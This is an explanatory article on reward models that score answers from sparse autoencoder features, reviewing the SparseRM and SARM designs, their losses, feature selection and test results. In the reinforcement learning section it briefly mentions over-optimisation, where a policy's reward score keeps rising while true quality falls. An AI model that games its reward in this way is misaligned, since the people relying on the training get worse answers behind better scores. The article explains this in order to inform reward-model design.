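# Reward models built on sparse autoencoder features

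## Reward models and sparse autoencoders

A reward model gives an answer a score meant to predict how much people would prefer it. Developers use these scores to train language models, the networks behind chat assistants, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training produces far too many answers for people to judge them all, so the reward model scores them instead. Developers usually make a reward model by retraining a whole language model on human comparisons of answers. This takes a lot of computing, and the resulting score comes without an explanation.

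Two designs from 2025 put a sparse autoencoder (SAE) between a language model and the preference score. An SAE is a network that splits the language model's internal state into many separate features, most of them inactive for any given text. A small trained layer can then turn these features into a score. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) does this on top of a language model whose weights stay fixed. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2025) builds the SAE into a reward model, called SARM, and then trains that model.

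### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which a language model writes both answers and a human labeller picks the better one, without having to give either an absolute score.

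To get from comparisons to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A gap of 1.2 gives a probability of about 0.77, and a gap of zero gives 0.5. Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

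Loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

For the pair with the gap of 1.2, the loss is 0.26. If the reward model ranked the two answers the wrong way round, with a gap of −1.2, the loss would be 1.46. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the predicted probability of the preferred answer, which is 0.77 for the misjudged pair and 0.23 for the correctly judged one. Training is therefore driven mostly by the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

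The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so scores of 5.0 and 3.8 predict the same preference as scores of 1.2 and 0. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A single score therefore has no meaning by itself, and nothing in the loss makes scores for different prompts comparable. The formula also assumes that all labellers share one scale. If half of them like short answers and half like long ones, the best-fitting gap between a short and a long answer is zero, although no labeller is indifferent.

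### From language model to reward model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a hidden state for every token. A hidden state is a vector of numbers (often 4,096 of them in a model with 8 billion weights). An output layer normally turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that output layer with a linear layer whose single output, the score, is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. This new layer is called the reward head, and the language model underneath it is the backbone. A dense head is a reward head that takes in the whole hidden state, with no SAE.

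The dense head in this example has only about 4,096 weights, so nearly all the training effort goes into the backbone. Full fine-tuning can change every backbone weight, and the computer has to store a gradient for each one, plus the running averages used by the usual optimisers.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is an alternative that trains far fewer parameters. It freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while two thin matrices of rank 16 have about 131,000 in total, or 0.8% as many. Developers can add the product into W after training, so scoring takes no more computation than before. However, every training step still runs the text forward through the backbone's layers and sends gradients back through them.

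### Three uses of the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model being trained with the help of the reward model) writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Rafailov and colleagues give the standard objective as follows:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the copy, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. The penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. It also limits distribution shift, the difference between the answers a reward model was trained on and those it later has to score, by keeping the policy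 close to the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate. A policy that drifts too far can reach over-optimisation, where the reward score keeps rising while true quality falls.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's weights, so it needs no training run. The policy generates n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The method is simple, but each reply requires n generations and n scorings.

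The third use is choosing pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced to avoid the reinforcement learning loop. They start from the objective above, whose best possible policy has a known form: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula that extra term cancels, because both answers belong to the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

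DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_chosen|x) / π_ref(y_chosen|x)] − β log[π(y_rejected|x) / π_ref(y_rejected|x)] )

If β is 0.1 and the policy has tripled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the gap is 0.1 × log 6, or about 0.18, and the implied preference probability is only 0.54. With a small β, the probabilities must change a lot before the loss levels off.

DPO needs preference pairs but no separate reward model. When the pairs run out or become outdated, however, the policy generates new answers, and researchers use a reward model to select which pairs to train on. Liu and colleagues, for instance, discard a pair when the supposedly better answer gets the lower score.

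Best-of-n and filtering pairs depend only on how the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, because training trades off each gain in reward against the KL penalty. A reward model could rank answers well and still scale these gaps badly.

### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) explains that a language model represents more features than its hidden state has dimensions, so the features overlap and one number contributes to many unrelated features. An SAE tries to undo this superposition by rebuilding the hidden state from a much longer vector in which only a few entries are active.

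McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it with two functions. For a hidden state x,

encoder: f = act(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f has M entries, with M far larger than the length of x. Each entry is a feature, and its value, called the activation, measures how strongly the feature is present. The function "act" sets most entries to zero and leaves the rest positive. The decoder then approximates x from these remaining entries. Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector. The SAE learns from hidden states alone, so it needs no labels.

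Reconstruction by itself would not yield useful features, since a network with that many entries to spare could copy its input in countless uninformative ways. Something has to hold down the number of active features, and there are three common ways of doing so:

- Early SAEs set negative entries to zero (a ReLU activation) and added an L1 penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of all activations.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.
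- A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own learned threshold. An entry above its threshold passes through unchanged, and one below it becomes zero. The loss penalises the number of active features.

If five entries have the values 3.1, 2.2, 0.9, 0.4 and −1.0 before the activation function, ReLU keeps the four positive ones. The L1 penalty used in training shrinks all four, so even a clearly present feature, like the one at 3.1, comes out weaker than it should. TopK with k = 2 keeps 3.1 and 2.2 at full size. JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 keeps 3.1, 2.2 and 0.9, and on another token it might keep only one of the five entries or all of them. McDougall and colleagues, who favour JumpReLU, say that both newer methods better separate deciding which features are active from estimating how strong they are. TopK also lets the user set the sparsity directly, which is why Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues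 (2024) proposed it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They also found changes to the training that leave few dead features (features that never become active), and trained an SAE with 16 million features on the hidden states of GPT-4.

Written out, the decoder turns a hidden state into a weighted sum:

x ≈ b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Each d is a feature direction, the vector that the decoder adds to the reconstruction when that feature is active. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary. If 50 features are active, the sum has 50 terms and a constant, however large M is.

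The sum shows why an SAE might make a preference score readable. A dense head computes w · x for some weight vector w. Replacing x with the sum gives a constant plus one term fᵢ(w · dᵢ) for each active feature, so a person can inspect each feature's contribution to the score. However, the sum only approximates x. The part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to reconstruct can still affect a dense head, but it can't affect a reward head that uses only the feature activations.

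Liu and Deng stress that each feature also has two vectors. The encoder's vector determines when the feature becomes active, and the decoder's vector is what the feature adds when it is active. Because the two vectors can differ, a feature's activation differs from the projection of the hidden state onto the feature's direction. Most features have an activation of exactly zero, but their projections are rarely zero. SARM computes its score from activations, while SparseRM uses projections.

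### Public dictionaries

Training SAEs for every layer of a model takes substantial resources. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) suite required about 110 petabytes of storage, and its trained networks total over a trillion parameters, according to the announcement. A team building a reward model on SAE features can avoid this work by using published SAEs, if they exist for its backbone. Google DeepMind (2024) released the original Gemma Scope in July 2024, and *Llama Scope* (2024) followed in October. The largest recent addition from outside Google is the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

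| Suite | Language models | SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | Several hundred, JumpReLU |
| *Llama Scope* | Llama 3.1 8B | 256, with 32K or 128K features |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | JumpReLU, on every layer, with 16K to 1M features |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | TopK with k of 50 or 100, on every layer, with 32K to 128K features |

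Smaller releases provide SAEs for some other models. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* covers one of the larger open models, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, also lists SAEs for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and gpt-oss.

The text an SAE learned from matters for reward modelling. Reward models score chat answers, but most of these SAEs come from base models, which have only learned to continue text. Only one of the seven backbones in *Qwen-Scope* is chat-tuned. McDougall and colleagues supply a chat version of every SAE in their suite. They made these by further training the base-model SAEs on answers that the chat-tuned Gemma models wrote to prompts from two public collections. All four suites cover language models, not reward models. Fine-tuning a backbone on preference pairs changes its hidden states, so an existing SAE may fit them less well.

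New dictionaries may also depend on fewer laboratories than the table suggests. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team says it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

### How features get their labels

An SAE's features are numbered but not named. A single dictionary contains tens of thousands of them, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use another language model instead. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and later projects follow it closely.

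*DLM-Scope* (2026) runs five million tokens of text through the model in windows of 128 tokens and records where each feature is active. For each feature, it collects the windows with the strongest activations, some with weaker ones, and some random windows as negative examples. A judge model (GPT-4o-mini) is given the strongest windows, with the active places marked, and writes a short description as the feature's label. It then gets unmarked windows and predicts from the label alone which of them activate the feature. The label's score is the share of correct predictions.

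Checking a feature's label costs more than writing it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 features, $5 to write the labels and $45 to score them. The scoring used two tests with 100 examples each. In the detection test, the judge decides whether a whole sentence activates the feature, and in the fuzzing test, it decides whether highlighted words do. At that rate, a dictionary of 65,536 features would cost around $6,000, which a laboratory can afford but which is enough to tempt people to skip the scoring.

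A high score can overstate how well a label describes a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the first papers to apply SAEs to language models, found much lower scores on random text than on a mixture of random and top-activating text, though SAE features still beat the baselines on both. Liu and Deng raise a deeper objection. A label summarises the texts in which a feature is active, which is a correlation and doesn't show how removing the feature would change the model's computation. They tested features in two Gemma 2 models for ties to a coherent group of output tokens, and about a quarter passed, though the share depends on their thresholds. A feature that fails may have another role inside the network, such as directing attention, that no summary of texts would reveal. In a reward model, a label such as "ethical considerations"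 therefore describes where a feature tends to appear, but doesn't establish whether the reward responds to ethics.

### Learned feedback patterns

The idea of reading preferences through an SAE is older than SparseRM and SARM. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) examined the activations of a language model policy trained on feedback to find out whether it had learned the preferences behind that feedback.

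They used four small models: Pythia with 70 and 160 million parameters, GPT-Neo with 125 million, and Gemma with 2 billion. They trained the three smallest with PPO to write film reviews with a positive tone. The reward came from the VADER lexicon, a list of words that human annotators had rated from −4 to +4. For two other tasks, they trained all four models with DPO, once to be more helpful and harmless and once to be toxic.

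After training, Marks and colleagues picked the five layers whose weights had changed most and trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on those layers' activations. They used the SAEs' reconstructions as condensed versions of the activations. They then assembled triples of texts that differed in the quality under study, such as "That movie was great", "okay" and "awful", and measured how far the condensed activations of the good and bad texts were from those of the neutral one. They used these signed distances as targets for a linear probe, which predicts the feedback from the condensed activations.

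On the two DPO tasks, the probe only had to tell positive from negative, and it was right at least 99.80% of the time. This test was easy because a language model had rewritten each text to be clearly good or clearly bad, and a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in the probe's inputs. A network that had never received any feedback might also separate such texts.

The probes did poorly on the harder, graded task. The rank correlation between predicted and true word ratings was small but statistically significant for the larger Pythia model (0.093), and not significant for the other two models (0.042 and 0.023). The probes got the sign right for 76 to 92% of words. One failure for GPT-Neo was "precious", which had a predicted rating of −0.81 and a true rating of 2.7.

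Marks and colleagues also used GPT-4 to describe features and identify those relevant to the task. On inputs with strongly positive predicted feedback, the relevant features were active 14 to 20% of the time, compared with 4 to 9% for the average feature. Switching off the relevant features lowered the average reward slightly in two models (from 1.95 to 1.69 in the clearer case) and left it unchanged in the third. Marks and colleagues caution that an SAE can learn features that blend several others or that the model does not use, in which case the probe's explanation would be misleading.

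They used their probe to inspect a policy after it was trained, and did not train any model on the probe's output. SparseRM and SARM use the same components to produce the reward score itself.

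## A preference score from a frozen language model

SparseRM adds a small trained network to a language model and leaves the language model unchanged. Liu and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China and Huawei published it in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. They build on earlier findings that a language model's hidden states already contain information about whether a text is true or safe, often along a few directions. If so, a reward model only needs to extract this information. SparseRM takes candidate directions from a published SAE, uses preference pairs to choose which ones to keep, and projects the hidden state onto those. A small reward head then turns the projections into a score.

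### Ranking features by how often they are active

The backbone runs twice on each preference pair, once on the prompt with the chosen answer and once on the prompt with the rejected answer. From each run, Liu and colleagues keep the hidden state of the last token at one layer. A token's hidden state can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole answer. The SAE's encoder then converts this hidden state into feature activations.

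The next step is to count. For every feature j in the dictionary, Liu and colleagues compute

separation score of j = share of chosen answers with j active − share of rejected answers with j active

Suppose a feature is active on 620 of 1,000 chosen answers and on 210 of 1,000 rejected ones. Its separation score is 0.62 − 0.21 = 0.41. A feature active on 80 chosen answers and 300 rejected ones has a score of −0.22. The 128 features with the highest scores form the positive group, and the 128 with the lowest scores form the negative group.

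Because both answers in a pair share a prompt, a feature that responds only to the subject of the prompt is active equally often in chosen and rejected answers, and its separation score is zero. However, the score ignores how strongly a feature is active, so a feature that is present in every answer but twice as strong in the chosen ones also scores zero.

The separation score comes from work on a different problem. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that indicate whether a language model can recall facts about a given person, film, city or song. They used stricter criteria for accepting features. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of entity, so that a feature specific to films could not rank first. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens, because these probably respond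 to something more general. Finally, they changed the strength of the best features inside the model and checked that its behaviour changed.

SparseRM's published procedure has no equivalent of these steps. A feature can therefore enter the top 128 because it responds to an incidental pattern in the dataset, such as how the chosen answers tend to end. Using the last token makes this pattern more likely to matter.

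In a dictionary this large, features can also score well by chance. If a dictionary had 131,000 features, as many Gemma Scope dictionaries do, and all were unrelated to preference and active on 10% of answers, the difference between the two shares would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 answers on each side. The top 128 features would then all show a difference of more than 4 points by chance. A score of 0.41 is far larger than this, but features near the bottom of the selected group could be noise.

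### From projections to a score

SparseRM needs the SAE's encoder only for choosing features. To score a new answer, it takes the hidden state z of the last token and computes the inner product with each of the 256 selected feature directions:

v = (z · d₁, z · d₂, …, z · d₂₅₆)

Every direction in the Gemma dictionaries has length one (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024, *Gemma Scope*). Each inner product is therefore the length of the hidden state's component along that direction, with a minus sign if the component points the opposite way. Almost all 256 numbers are non-zero for every answer, including those for features that are inactive on it.

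These numbers go into the reward head, a network with one hidden layer of 512 units and a single output. The head has about 130,000 weights, which are the only part of SparseRM that training changes.

A toy example has three-number hidden states, two directions and a linear head. The first direction, (1, 0, 0), comes from the positive group and has a head weight of 0.5. The second, (0, 0.6, 0.8), comes from the negative group and has a weight of −0.5.

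| | Hidden state | Projection on first direction | Projection on second direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | (2, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 |
| Rejected answer | (1, 2, 1) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 2.0 = −0.5 |

The chosen answer has the higher score, by a gap of 1.2.

A dense head with no SAE could produce the same scores. Adding the two directions, each multiplied by its head weight, gives the single vector (0.5, −0.3, −0.4). Its inner product is 0.7 with the chosen state and −0.5 with the rejected state, as before. The projections are a linear function of the hidden state, so a linear head on them is a dense head whose weight vector must be a combination of the selected directions.

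The actual head has a hidden layer of 512 units, but the same argument applies to its first set of weights. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the 256 projections, which is also a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. SparseRM is therefore a small network on the dense hidden state, with a restriction on the directions its first layer can use. For Gemma 2 9B, the restriction leaves 256 of the hidden state's 3,584 dimensions, or about 7%.

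Training the head can give a direction from either group a positive or negative effect on the score. In the toy case, the direction from the positive group raises the score and the one from the negative group lowers it. If the head has a hidden layer, the effect of one projection can also depend on the others.

### The margin loss

Liu and colleagues train the head with a margin loss instead of the Bradley-Terry loss:

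Loss = max(0, γ − (s_chosen − s_rejected))

Here s is the score, and γ is a positive number called the margin. The loss is zero when the chosen answer's score exceeds the rejected answer's by at least γ. Below that margin, the loss increases linearly as the gap shrinks or becomes negative.

The toy pair has a gap of 1.2, so with γ = 1 its loss is zero and it no longer affects the weights. Its Bradley-Terry loss is about 0.26 and would keep pushing the two scores apart. The table compares the two losses for this gap and two smaller ones. The gradient columns show how strongly each loss pushes the scores apart.

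| Gap | Margin loss (γ = 1) | Gradient | Bradley-Terry loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| −1.2 | 2.2 | 1 | 1.46 | 0.77 |

The margin loss gives each pair either full weight or none, so a narrowly correct pair gets the same weight as a badly wrong one. The Bradley-Terry loss instead gives most weight to the badly wrong pair and a little to an easy one.

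γ mainly sets the units of the score, because multiplying all of a head's scores by ten doesn't change how it ranks answers. Unlike a Bradley-Terry gap, a gap between these scores does not correspond to a probability of preference. The scores can still be used to filter preference pairs, as Liu and colleagues do with SparseRM, but a developer who wanted to use them for reinforcement learning would first have to check how they are scaled.

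### Tasks and training data

Liu and colleagues tested SparseRM with the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B as backbones. They trained a separate reward model for each of three tasks, with its own selected features and its own head. None is a general-purpose reward model of the kind developers use to train a chat assistant.

The first task, truthfulness, uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. Liu and colleagues made about 2,500 preference pairs from it and split them 4:1:5 into training, validation and test sets, with about 1,000 pairs for training and 1,250 for testing. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so each appears in about three pairs on average. If the split was by pair and not by question, most test questions also appeared in training, which would make the test easier than a test on new questions.

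The other two tasks concern safety. One uses PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers to potentially harmful requests, and the other uses red-teaming data, in which people wrote prompts to provoke bad answers. From each dataset, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 examples to train the reward model and 1,000 to validate it, and they held out another 1,000 for testing.

Some of these preferences may be easy to detect from the surface of the text. Liu and colleagues give a policy demonstrations of red-teaming pairs. In one, about scaring somebody with a gun, the preferred reply is a long, polite refusal and the rejected reply is one curt sentence. The pairs about stealing clothes and religious killings are similar. If the dataset's pairs resemble these, a reward model could judge many of them correctly from length or the typical wording of a refusal.

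Other pairs are less clear-cut. One demonstration for the SafeRLHF task has a question about swapping price tags in a supermarket. The rejected answer calls this a great way to save money. The preferred answer also begins by agreeing that it can save money, then moves on to coupons and store brands. It is better than the rejected answer but still not a good one, and this distinction affects the choice of loss.

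### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Accuracy here is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen answer the higher score, so guessing would produce 50%. With Gemma 2 9B as the backbone, SparseRM reached 94.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF, 90.2% on the red-teaming data and 93.6% on TruthfulQA.

Liu and colleagues compared it with four other reward models, all fine-tuned with LoRA on the same small datasets. StandardRM is the usual design, a language model with a scalar output. GeneralizableRM adds a training term that regularises the hidden states, which is meant to improve results on new data. JudgeLM and GRAM are generative reward models, which use a language model's text output to judge answers.

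On the 9B backbone, SparseRM had the highest accuracy on TruthfulQA and beat most of the others on the two safety datasets. Liu and colleagues call its performance comparable to GRAM's. With Llama 3.1 8B, they compared it only with the scalar and generative methods that had done well before, and SparseRM ranked first on the red-teaming data.

This is a good result for a head on a frozen backbone, but the small dataset favored SparseRM. It had far fewer weights to fit than the competing methods, which adjusted tens of millions or more using about 1,000 labelled examples. Fine-tuning a whole backbone becomes worthwhile with large amounts of data, such as the hundreds of thousands of preference pairs some developers have.

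High accuracy on held-out pairs also doesn't guarantee good choices among a policy's own answers. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes reward models that put a linear head on the frozen hidden states of vision-language models. These heads performed strongly, which supports the view that frozen states contain much of the needed information. However, higher preference accuracy did not always lead to better best-of-n selection. Retraining the heads on checked outputs from the policy improved their selection of captions but lowered their benchmark accuracy.

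### Tests of layer, number of features and loss

The backbone's layers differ in how clearly they represent truth or safety, so Liu and colleagues tried several. For Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 of 26 gave the best average accuracy. For Gemma 2 9B, they could compare only layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42, and layer 31 did best. For Llama 3.1 8B, they used layer 15 of 32. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar pattern for their entity features in Gemma 2 2B, where separation scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off.

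Liu and colleagues also varied K, the number of features in each group, from 8 to 512. On the 9B backbone, accuracy was lower when K was below 128, and it improved little or fell when K was above 128. They suggest that small groups miss relevant features and that large groups add noisy or irrelevant ones. The second explanation is plausible because the lower a feature ranks, the harder it is to distinguish from an unrelated feature that ranks there by chance. If they chose the layer and K using test accuracy, the final figures for SparseRM would also be slightly too high.

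The remaining tests used hidden states from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B and changed the loss or the input to the head. The first row is standard SparseRM.

| Input to the head | Loss | PKU-SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projections on selected directions | Margin | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Projections on selected directions | Bradley-Terry | 94.0% | 88.7% | 91.4% |
| Projections on selected directions | Binary cross-entropy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 86.3% |
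| Projections on random directions | Margin | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Activations of selected features | Margin | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

Binary cross-entropy did worst, losing 7 to 9 points. This loss treats each answer separately and trains the head to label every chosen answer as good and every rejected answer as bad. That is a mistake because the preferred answer to the supermarket question, for example, would be labeled "good" although a rejected answer to another prompt might be better. A loss based on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt avoids this problem.

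Liu and colleagues say the margin loss works well because it optimises score differences directly. That explains why it beat binary cross-entropy, but not why it beat the Bradley-Terry loss by 0.4 to 2.2 points, since that loss also depends only on the difference. One possible reason is that the Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening the score gap on easy pairs, which may cause a head trained on only 1,000 pairs to overfit to them. The experiments don't test this.

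### Selected directions and random directions

The last two rows of the table show how much the SAE contributes. Feature activations, which an SAE is designed to produce, were weaker inputs than projections by about 2 points on every dataset. Liu and colleagues attribute this to sparsity. Only a few of the 256 selected features are active on any given answer, so the head receives mostly zeros. If two answers have projections of 0.6 and 0.1 on a feature's direction and the feature becomes active only at 0.8, both activations are zero, and only the projections preserve the difference between the answers.

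SparseRM's head therefore takes a dense input, despite its name. The SAE's sparsity matters during selection, when the count of active features determines which directions to keep. The head then uses ordinary linear projections of the hidden state onto those directions.

The comparison with random directions measures how much this selection helps. The random directions came within 1.4 points of the selected ones on PKU-SafeRLHF, 2.2 on the red-teaming data and 2.9 on TruthfulQA. They also did about as well as the feature activations, slightly better on one dataset and slightly worse on the other two.

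We can expect random directions to do well because projecting vectors onto 256 of them roughly preserves the distances between the vectors, up to a common scale, with a typical error of about 4%. If chosen and rejected answers lie well apart in the hidden state, they will mostly stay apart in the projections, whichever random directions are used. A dense head that took all 3,584 numbers scored at most 0.3 points above SparseRM, which also suggests that most of the accuracy comes from the backbone's hidden state.

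The selected directions still seem better than random ones. When accuracy is near 94%, a gain of 1.4 points removes a sizable share of the remaining errors. The selected directions made 20% fewer errors than random directions on PKU-SafeRLHF, 18% fewer on the red-teaming data and 31% fewer on TruthfulQA.

The evidence for this is moderately strong. With 1,000 test pairs, the difference between two accuracies in this range has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.4 points, assuming the two measurements are independent. By that standard, only the TruthfulQA difference is clearly more than chance. Both heads were tested on the same pairs, which reduces the noise, and all three differences are in the same direction. But Liu and colleagues report only one figure for each setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

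It is also unclear what the test compares, because "random directions" could mean arbitrary vectors or directions drawn at random from the SAE's own dictionary. Comparing against arbitrary vectors would test the SAE and the ranking together, while comparing against random dictionary directions would test only the ranking, not whether an SAE is needed.

A more informative control would generate a large random dictionary, rank its entries on the same preference pairs and keep the best 256. If these did as well as the SAE's directions, the ranking would explain the SAE's performance. A control that takes even less compute would use the difference between the average chosen and average rejected hidden states, a direction that requires no dictionary.

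Researchers have run controls of the first kind on other tasks, with conflicting results. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which they had fixed either the feature directions or the activation patterns at random values. These came close to fully trained SAEs on three measures:

- On interpretability, they scored 0.87, against 0.90 for trained SAEs.
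- On sparse probing, where a classifier uses only a few features, they scored 0.69 against 0.72.
- On causal editing, where researchers change the model's behaviour through its features, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data with known features. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of these features, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the data. An SAE can thus reconstruct hidden states fairly well using directions that don't match the true features.

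*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) found the opposite on the task of matching an item, such as a formal mathematical expression or a knowledge-graph term, to its correct counterpart. The control replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one that had the same number of features (131,072) and the same sparsity. The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons. On formal mathematics, it led by 0.10 to 0.55 in mean reciprocal rank, a measure that equals 1 when the correct match always comes first. The random encoder did worse than the plain hidden state in every row of the comparison.

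The two results may be compatible. The matching method depends on which features are active, so random features seriously weaken it. SparseRM trains a head that can recombine its inputs freely and so compensate for poorly chosen directions. Its setup is therefore closer to those in which random baselines do well, which is consistent with the small gap in its own test.

### Dictionaries from another version of the model

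The reward model's backbones are instruction-tuned, but two of the three SAEs were trained on base models. *Llama Scope* trained its SAEs on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma Scope offers only base-model SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Liu and colleagues justify using them by citing evidence from Gemma Scope's developers that base-model SAEs also work on the tuned models.

The 9B model is probably an exception. Lieberum and colleagues released base-model SAEs for all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, but their SAEs for the instruction-tuned version cover only layers 9, 20 and 31. Liu and colleagues name these same three layers as the only ones available. The design tests on the 9B backbone therefore seem to have used a dictionary that matched the model, so they don't measure the effect of a mismatch.

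Ferrando and colleagues provide some evidence that directions survive instruction tuning. They found a direction in the base version of Gemma 2 2B that indicates an unknown entity, and added it to the hidden states of the chat version. The chat model then refused to answer almost 100% of questions about unknown entities. They also added randomly chosen feature directions as a comparison. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

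A mismatch should do limited harm to SparseRM, because its head learns from the tuned model's own hidden states and can adapt to whatever the projections contain. The encoder may misidentify which features are active, leading to a worse selection, but the results for random directions suggest that a worse selection lowers accuracy by only a few points.

### Labels of the selected features

SAE features have labels, unlike random directions, and this may be an advantage that accuracy figures don't capture. For TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues looked up the 9B model's ten highest-ranked features on Neuronpedia and reported that four relate directly to judging whether a statement is correct. Their labels concern untrue remarks, disagreeing or negating, jokes and pranks, and statements that conclude or sum up.

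Only the label about untrue remarks is plainly about correctness. Negation and joking are less directly related to it, since a truthful answer to a misleading question often has to deny something. The feature for concluding statements may reflect where SparseRM takes its hidden state, at the end of an answer, more than it reflects truth.

The four labels do not establish that the model has an internal mechanism for judging answers or that the SAE decodes it, though Liu and colleagues take them as evidence of both. The labels cover only four of the 256 directions, and the ranking shows only that these features are active more often on one kind of answer than on the other. The labels also describe activations, whereas the head uses projections, so the direction of the joking feature can change the score of an answer that contains no joke.

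## A sparse layer inside a trained reward model

SARM makes the SAE part of the reward model. Its head takes sparse feature activations as input. Reward training changes the backbone layers that produce these activations, unlike in SparseRM. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the University of Science and Technology of China, published it at the same AAAI conference as SparseRM.

SARM is meant to improve on multidimensional reward models, an earlier attempt at explainable scores. Such a model gives an answer separate marks for qualities like helpfulness and verbosity, then combines the marks into one score. Training one requires people to rate answers on every quality, and the marks remain unexplained. SARM needs only ordinary preference pairs, because the SAE finds its features without labels.

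### An SAE for the ends of sentences

Most SAEs learn from the hidden states of all tokens in a text, so many of their features respond to a particular word or token pattern. Zhang and colleagues wanted features that describe the content of a whole passage, so they trained their own SAE on only the hidden state of each sentence's last token. This token is usually a punctuation mark, but its hidden state can reflect the whole sentence. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence from interpretability research that such tokens have distinctive activation patterns.

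The training text was 50 million sequences from OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages, with about 1 billion tokens in total. That is an average of 20 tokens per sequence, so the SAE learned from about one hidden state in 20. It is a TopK SAE with 16 times as many features as the hidden state has numbers, and k is 3/64 of the hidden size. Zhang and colleagues placed it halfway up the backbone. They reasoned that early layers mostly assemble tokens into words and late layers mostly prepare the next-token prediction. For the two Llama backbones, these ratios give the following sizes:

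| | 3B backbone | 8B backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 14 of 28 | 16 of 32 |
| Hidden size | 3,072 | 4,096 |
| Features | 49,152 | 65,536 |
| Active features (k) | 144 | 192 |
| Weights in the encoder | 151 million | 268 million |

SARM later scores an answer from the hidden state of the final token of the prompt and answer together. Training the SAE on final tokens brings it closer to this use, but the match is imperfect. An answer can be hundreds of tokens long, and in the chat format it ends with a marker that closes the assistant's turn, which web sentences normally lack.

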